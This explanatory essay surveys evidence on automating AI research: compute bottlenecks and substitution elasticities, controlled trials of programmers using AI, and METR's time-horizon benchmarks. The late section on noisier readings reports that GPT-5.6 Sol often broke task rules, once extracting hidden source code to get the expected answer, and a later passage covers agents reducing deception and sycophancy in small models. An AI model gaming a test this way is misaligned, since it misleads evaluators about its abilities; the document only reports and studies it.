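The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Computation costs much less per unit than it did in 2014, but a frontier-size experiment needs so much more of it that the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when they can't easily replace something. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean fixed proportions.

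So the same purchases imply either that labour replaces compute very easily or that it can't replace it at all, depending on what size of experiment researchers need. If a fixed size is enough, those experiments have become cheap, and better algorithms will make them cheaper still. If the necessary size grows with the largest models, better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiment and the full training run more efficient by the same amount, and the company can run the same number of frontier-size experiments as before.

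One statistical argument favours the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but it changed the estimate completely. However, the data are weakest here. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio were constant, getting its value wrong would do no harm. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. The second version's close fit is also weak evidence for it, because the same training-compute figures appear on both sides of the equation.

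The substitutes result is also less secure than it looks, because the estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper calls the 0.89 qualitatively similar, but by its own condition an explosion becomes implausible below 1.

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have also borrowed estimates from other industries, such as an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the usual range of economic estimates, roughly 0.45 to 0.87, to calculate how fast software progress could become. If labour and compute have equal shares, unlimited AI labour would make progress 2 times as fast as today at the low end of that range and 100 times as fast at the high end.

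Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. The ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two in the studies, but would change by a factor of thousands in an explosion. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

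Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because its conversations with AI researchers made a speed limit below tenfold seem implausible. The estimate therefore rests partly on a judgement about the possible speed-up, not a measurement. Forethought also thinks the difference between 0.83 and 1 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with equal shares and a thousand times the labour, the formula already gives 10 times the pace at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1.

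### Can AI researchers manage with smaller experiments?

If small experiments give reliable answers about large models, the shortage of computing power for experiments mostly goes away. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

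This is evidence for a slightly different claim, because OpenAI was predicting how well a planned model would perform when scaled up. A researcher with a new idea has to find out whether it will beat the existing method at full size, and small tests can rank the two incorrectly. Gundlach's group found that some of the most important innovations save more compute in larger runs, so a small test would have undervalued them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, leaves it uncertain how far many small experiments could replace large ones, because some algorithms work only at large scale.

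The optimists have a better argument from history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. Forethought argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is hard to reconcile with fixed proportions, but it doesn't rule out an elasticity of 0.5, because the number of researchers also grew and may have partly made up for the missing experiments.

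The answer probably differs between kinds of research. METR (2026) notes that the value of a pretraining idea for the largest models may not become clear until somebody has spent millions of dollars on training. Ideas for later training, or for running a finished model more cheaply, can be much cheaper to check. AI researchers with few chips would presumably concentrate on these, and Forethought expects one good route to be enough. But a cheap route can also offer limited gains, as with the kernels that can improve by a factor of two at most.

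### Better experiments and more efficient code

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could check the code for subtle errors before using any chips, pick the most informative test, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear.

Some direct evidence on choosing experiments comes from *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems. Each person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

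If a whole company could save that much, its chips would do the work of 2.3 times as many. In the example with σ = 0.5, ten times the labour would raise research effort fourfold instead of twofold, and the ceiling would rise from 2.2 to 5.1. There would still be a ceiling, but it would keep rising as long as research taste kept improving.

These tasks are still far from the work of a frontier company, though. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on a single chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback. They also found that the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, much more slowly than the models' efficiency has improved.

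In theory, more efficient code could do more than better judgement. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Because both inputs double, R doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. Forethought thinks this removes the basis of the objection, which assumed that one input was fixed.

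The argument holds if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow with frontier models, the gain cancels out, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. The improvements must also help with experiments as much as with running AI researchers. Otherwise, experiments gradually become the scarcer input.

METR set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since the agents had continuous access to four groups of chips and probably used them wastefully, but that a more efficient setup would be unlikely to raise the largest improvement they found. A shortage of good ideas, rather than of computing power, seems to have limited the result.

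### Buying more chips

Companies can also add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute rises 3.3-fold alongside the tenfold rise in labour, research effort rises 5.2-fold at σ = 0.5, compared with twofold when the stock of chips is fixed.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI progress to stall, but accepting it means giving up the claim that software alone could produce an explosion and relying on the slower economic loop from the last section. Data centre construction may even slow down. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

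More chips also don't necessarily allow more frontier-size experiments, because the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the current growth in chips. A company could stop enlarging its biggest runs and use the new chips for more experiments that might find better algorithms, but it would give up some of the improvement from scale, at least for a while.

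### Waiting for training runs

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a new idea may not help the AIs doing the research until somebody trains a new model that uses it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. If every new generation takes that long to train, progress can't speed up indefinitely.

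Companies can reduce this delay by shortening training. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's median estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the last section's r = 1.2 example, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from ten to eleven. The delay is proportionally larger when progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

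A simple simulation gave longer delays. It starts when AI has just automated all of AI research and software efficiency is doubling about every month. It then counts the months until efficiency becomes infinite, which is possible because the simulation, like the growth equation, includes no physical limit.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
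|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two methods disagree because the 20% figure assumes that training runs get shorter as AI gradually takes over research, while in the simulation full automation arrives when runs are still long. A sudden shift to full automation would therefore lose more time to retraining than a gradual one. Retraining does not stop the acceleration in either method.

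The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and lengthening them further stops making economic sense. Eth and Davidson argue that companies choose how long to train, and would choose much shorter runs if a model went out of date within weeks. That seems right, but a shorter run on the same chips uses less compute, so the company first has to find efficiency gains to make up for the difference. To use more chips on one short run, it also has to be able to split the work across them.

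Some improvements don't require a new model. Engineers can improve the scaffold (the code around a model that gives it tools and memory), write better instructions, make the model run faster, or give an existing model a short period of further training. Researchers can also keep looking for better algorithms while the next model trains. Nobody knows how far such changes can go before further progress requires training a new model from scratch.

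### Experiments that could settle the question

The historical data don't show which of the two versions of the elasticity is right, and more years of the same kind of data may not help much. Prices, staff, chips and the size of training runs all changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and colleagues, call their own findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's October 2026 model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which Tadepalli recommends as a subject for future research.

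A company could settle the question by randomly giving some research teams extra people, some extra chips, some both and some neither. If extra people achieved little without extra chips, labour and compute would be complements. Cunningham and colleagues propose this design but consider it expensive. As cheaper versions, they suggest using AI agents as the extra labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

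The survey would have trouble distinguishing between the values of σ that matter. With a labour share of 0.55, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.38 times if σ is 0.5, 1.46 times if it is 1, and 1.51 times if it is 2. No manager can guess that precisely. An experiment that doubled labour would have the same problem unless it included a great many teams. Increasing labour tenfold would instead raise research effort 2, 3.5 or 4.8 times, and these results are much easier to tell apart. That is a good reason to run the experiment with AI agents, since a company can put ten times as many of them on a project for a week and then remove them.

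Nobody appears to have published the results of such an experiment. Whitfill and Wu announced in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside AI companies as future work. The tools for a small version now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that charges an AI research agent for generating data, training models and running evaluations, and allows no more of this work once the budget is spent. Researchers can vary the budget and keep everything else the same, but to estimate σ they would also have to vary the amount of AI labour separately.

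A small environment can't show whether frontier-size experiments are necessary, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two answers differ. To find out, researchers would have to test ideas at full scale, including some that looked good in small runs and some that looked bad. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this, and they would have to use some of them on ideas they expect to fail.

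## Controlled trials of programmers using AI

Since 2022, researchers have tested many times whether AI makes coding faster. This is much easier to test than whether a shortage of chips holds back research.

A randomised trial can show whether AI speeds up programmers, because chance decides who may use AI, or for which tasks. With enough tasks, those done with and without access to AI are about equally hard, so a difference in time that is too large to be luck must come from the AI. Usage figures can't show this because programmers choose when to use AI. If a company finds that code changes made with AI take 40 minutes on average and those made without it take 90, its programmers may have used AI for the easy jobs.

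### The first trials of Copilot

Researchers first tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked freelance programmers to write a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. Later estimates were lower. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, summarise trials at ANZ Bank and Google. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three more, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company.

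| Where | Programmers | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 95 | A small web server | 55.8% less time |
| ANZ Bank | About 100 | Algorithm exercises | 42.3% less time |
| Google | 96 | One realistic task | 21% less time |
| Three companies | 4,867 | Their ordinary jobs | 26% more tasks completed |

A web server is a standard exercise, and Copilot had probably learned from many similar programs. At Google, the time saving was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each programmer's skill and familiarity with the task. The three-company result comes from real work, but its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. It also measures the effect of offering people Copilot, and MIT Sloan reports that only about 60% had adopted it after a year, so those who used it presumably gained more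 than the average. According to InfoQ (2024), the companies ran these trials in 2022 and 2023 with a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Artificial tasks may favour AI, but counting finished pieces of real work can also mislead, because a programmer can split one change into two without getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR designed to avoid both problems. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

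Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they wrote the list first, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the code.

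The tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Other methods of calculation also showed a slowdown. Still, 16 people is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

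It seems odd that a tool people were free to ignore could slow them down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that it had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
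- Much of what a contributor needs to know about these projects is unwritten, and the AI didn't know it.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

The screen recordings fit this account. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often.

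The researchers found evidence against several mundane explanations for the slowdown, such as cheating or the use of outdated models. Ten possible causes remained unclear. One is that some developers may have accepted a slower pace because working with AI took less effort, though this wouldn't explain why they thought they had been faster.

Two of the five likely causes, familiarity and project size, are much weaker when someone starts a new program or works on unfamiliar code. AI could have greatly sped up such work even in early 2025, and this trial would not have detected it.

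### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, but they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Experience doesn't easily correct the mistake about AI's effect, because a developer does each task once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken.

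Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the freelancers in the first Copilot trial guessed a gain of about 35%, well below the measured 56%. Their task was short and self-contained, so AI may have helped more than they realised.

In the wider literature, people tend to overestimate how much AI coding assistants help. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of these tools and found that results based on opinion were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. Part of this difference may come from what the studies measured, since the review counted 187 different indicators of productivity or closely related concepts, and a typical study used about five.

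METR (2026) knows of no other field experiment that recorded both the perceived and measured effects for the same people. We therefore can't correct a self-report from 2026, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, by subtracting 40 points.

### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February, using data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial.

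| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the trial understates the saving, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others submitted tasks but didn't complete them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer completed none of the no-AI tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

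In a hypothetical example, a developer has eight small jobs that take 2 hours each by hand and two large ones that take 20 hours each. AI saves 5% of the time on the small jobs and cuts each large one to 2 hours. If the developer submits only the small jobs, the trial measures a 5% saving. On all ten jobs, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%.

METR notes that the refusals seem to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. This is more reassuring about the average task than about total hours, because the two missing jobs in the example account for most of the work.

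Other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Some also did different amounts of testing and documentation with AI than without it. METR is therefore probably right that the trial gives a lower bound, but it calls the data very weak evidence on how much the benefit has grown since early 2025.

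It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same task. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Trials also get more expensive as AI improves, because developers still have to do half of the work more slowly, without AI.

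An employer can get around some of these refusals. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a trial at a large Indian IT company that removed participants' existing AI tools without warning. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker set of Claude models or a stronger one, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Each person had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests. For half of the session the instructions were precise, and for the other half participants had to work out the requirements from an interview with a colleague who doesn't program. Working from an interview comes closer to what Brooks considered the hard part of software, deciding what to say.

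The trial finished in August 2026, and the results aren't out yet. The researchers dropped every task that the strongest available model solved on its first attempt when given the written instructions, so the results won't cover those tasks. This leaves room for the participants to contribute, but it also removes the work on which AI would have saved the most effort.

### Code that somebody has to maintain

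Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI takes other people longer to extend later, using 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without, and the median time was 30.7% lower for those with AI. In the second, the researchers randomly gave the resulting programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. Whether the original programmer had used AI made no significant difference to the new developers' speed or the quality of their code.

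This is good evidence that the assistants of late 2024 did not greatly harm this kind of code. But those assistants mostly suggested completions and answered questions in a chat, so the programmer still had to put the program together, whereas agents can write all of it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand what an agent has written for them in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a variation of noughts and crosses, randomly giving each either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own programs. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users scored slightly higher, but they scored lower after the researchers adjusted for the better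 programs they had started from. Most students still preferred the agent.

These were students working for less than an hour with GPT-4.1, a fairly old model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to professionals. The loss of understanding is harder to dismiss, since a better agent gives its user even less reason to read the code. That loss would matter less if agents also maintained the code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports an experiment without human participants, in which an agent built on code written either by people or by another agent. Agent-written code took extra work to maintain, and that work compounded as agents reused and extended the code.

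### Work that trials leave out

Current coding agents are much more capable than the tools used in any of the trials with published results. But trials of these agents won't be easy to interpret, because people now use AI in ways that don't fit the trial design.

Suppose a developer starts three agents at once, answers their questions as they come up, and has three finished changes an hour later. Each change took an hour to complete, but only 20 minutes of the developer's time on average. A trial that times single tasks can show no gain or a large one, depending on which figure the developer reports.

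METR (2026) used a different method to analyze 5,305 records of agent sessions by seven of its own staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

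One reason is that people take on different work once AI speeds it up. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and code changes, and values a balance of the two. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour, so the engineer makes five times as many code changes in the same working day. AI makes the old mix of work 1.67 times as fast and the new mix three times as fast. The value of the engineer's output rises 2.24-fold, which is between the two speedups.

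These figures can differ much more when AI makes a type of work take almost no effort. An engineer might use an agent to build a tool that would have taken a month by hand, and truthfully report saving a month, even though the tool is worth only an afternoon's work. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks". A trial that uses only tasks people would have done anyway excludes both these projects and any new ones that turn out to be very valuable.

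Trials of individual programmers also don't measure what happens when a whole organisation adopts AI. If one programmer in a team of ten gets an agent, the other nine can probably review the extra code. If all ten get one, review may become the bottleneck, as it did at Anthropic. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this in data from 718 firms. After the firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A randomised trial of this effect would have to assign whole teams or companies to work with or without AI, and few companies would now agree to work without it.

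## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Researchers can give an AI agent a whole task, let it work alone and check the result. They use people only for comparison, so developers who refuse to work without AI can't distort the test. This kind of test can show which parts of research an agent can do, but not how much it speeds up a company.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which stops being informative once the best models get nearly all of them right. METR wanted a scale that would cover many years of progress, so it rates each task by how long a person needs to complete it. The main measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

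In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan asked one of METR's researchers for examples of test tasks. The easiest take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled part of it takes about eight hours.

METR calculates the horizon in three steps:

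1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for any in which the agent broke the rules.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which the chance is 50% and 80%.

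The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher a, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a is 2.1, b is 0.7 and the task length t is in hours. The chance of success is then 80% for 2-hour tasks, 50% for 8-hour tasks and 20% for 32-hour tasks. Tasks with an 80% chance of success are therefore a quarter as long as those with a 50% chance.

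A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others, so a second try doesn't guarantee success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

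### Faster growth and noisier readings

In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated how fast the leading models' time horizon was doubling.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Growth has sped up on both sets of tasks, but how much depends on which set is used. In the recalculation, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

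The readings for individual models have become less precise as the models have improved:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
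| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | |

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could put an upper bound on its ability. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Estimates for recent models are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

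These errors make the speed of the trend uncertain, though its direction is clear. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. If Opus 4.6, released 14 months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. Given the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that could bend, and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, but not the growth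 since o1, whose time horizon was already above that range.

By June 2026, the result could depend mostly on how METR treated cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of attempts that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
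|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR had already reported in February 2026 that the enlarged set was nearly used up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November with much longer tasks, including some that were more open-ended.

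### Tidy tasks and a small group of people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. A program can score them, they don't involve dealing with anyone else, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. METR's 2025 paper listed these differences from real work and rated tasks by how messy they were. No model it tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

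METR agrees with much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. It also says that an 8-hour task takes a new hire or an outside contractor 8 hours, and that someone who knows the project could do it faster. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had worked on their projects for years, and AI slowed them down, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured horizon of an hour.

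AI agents can do much worse on real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours with about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would explain much of the gap but not all.

Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. He calculates that the original tasks had about three successful timings each, from people recruited mainly through METR staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's set had solutions online, so models may have seen the answers in training.

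Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the number of doublings between any two models would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast.

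The trend would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data. The tasks that matter most for current models are those that take 8 hours or more, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 in the January set and used estimates for the rest.

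Leaked answers could also bias the trend if newer models have memorised more of them. But memorised answers seem unlikely to explain most of a rise from minutes to many hours, and tests with other tasks and scoring methods also show large gains.

### Carrying out research towards a set goal

Anthropic repeats one of these tests with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would in a small series of experiments. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

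The possible speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code they use for large training runs, so the 52-fold figure does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. A person with more time might also get well past the 4-fold human figure. The test is most useful for comparing models on the same code, and by that measure Claude improved greatly in 11 months.

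METR's NanoGPT test shows that agents' gains depend heavily on the starting point. Volunteers had already cut this small language model's training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR started its agents from one of the latest versions and allowed up to $10,000 per attempt. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1%, much of it on ideas that failed, so even these small gains had some value. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

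Faster code is an easy goal to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a project on a more open question, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Agents running Claude proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with one another.

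Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

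The agents had far more working time than the two researchers, perhaps ten times as much if the researchers worked ordinary hours, so the agents weren't necessarily better researchers hour for hour. The result is no less useful to a company, which can easily start more agents. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products, possibly because agents that try many methods against the same score tend to find methods that suit the particular models and data in the test.

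In a later study of more problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This makes it unlikely that the supervision project succeeded only because of a lucky choice of problem. But researchers already knew how to measure each of these failures. The models were also small again, so it remains unclear whether such methods would work on large ones.

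### Judging what to do next

Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try. To test how well Claude can do this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its staff had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

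Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each percentage is based on 129 moments and could be off by 8 or 9 points by chance, so Claude has probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

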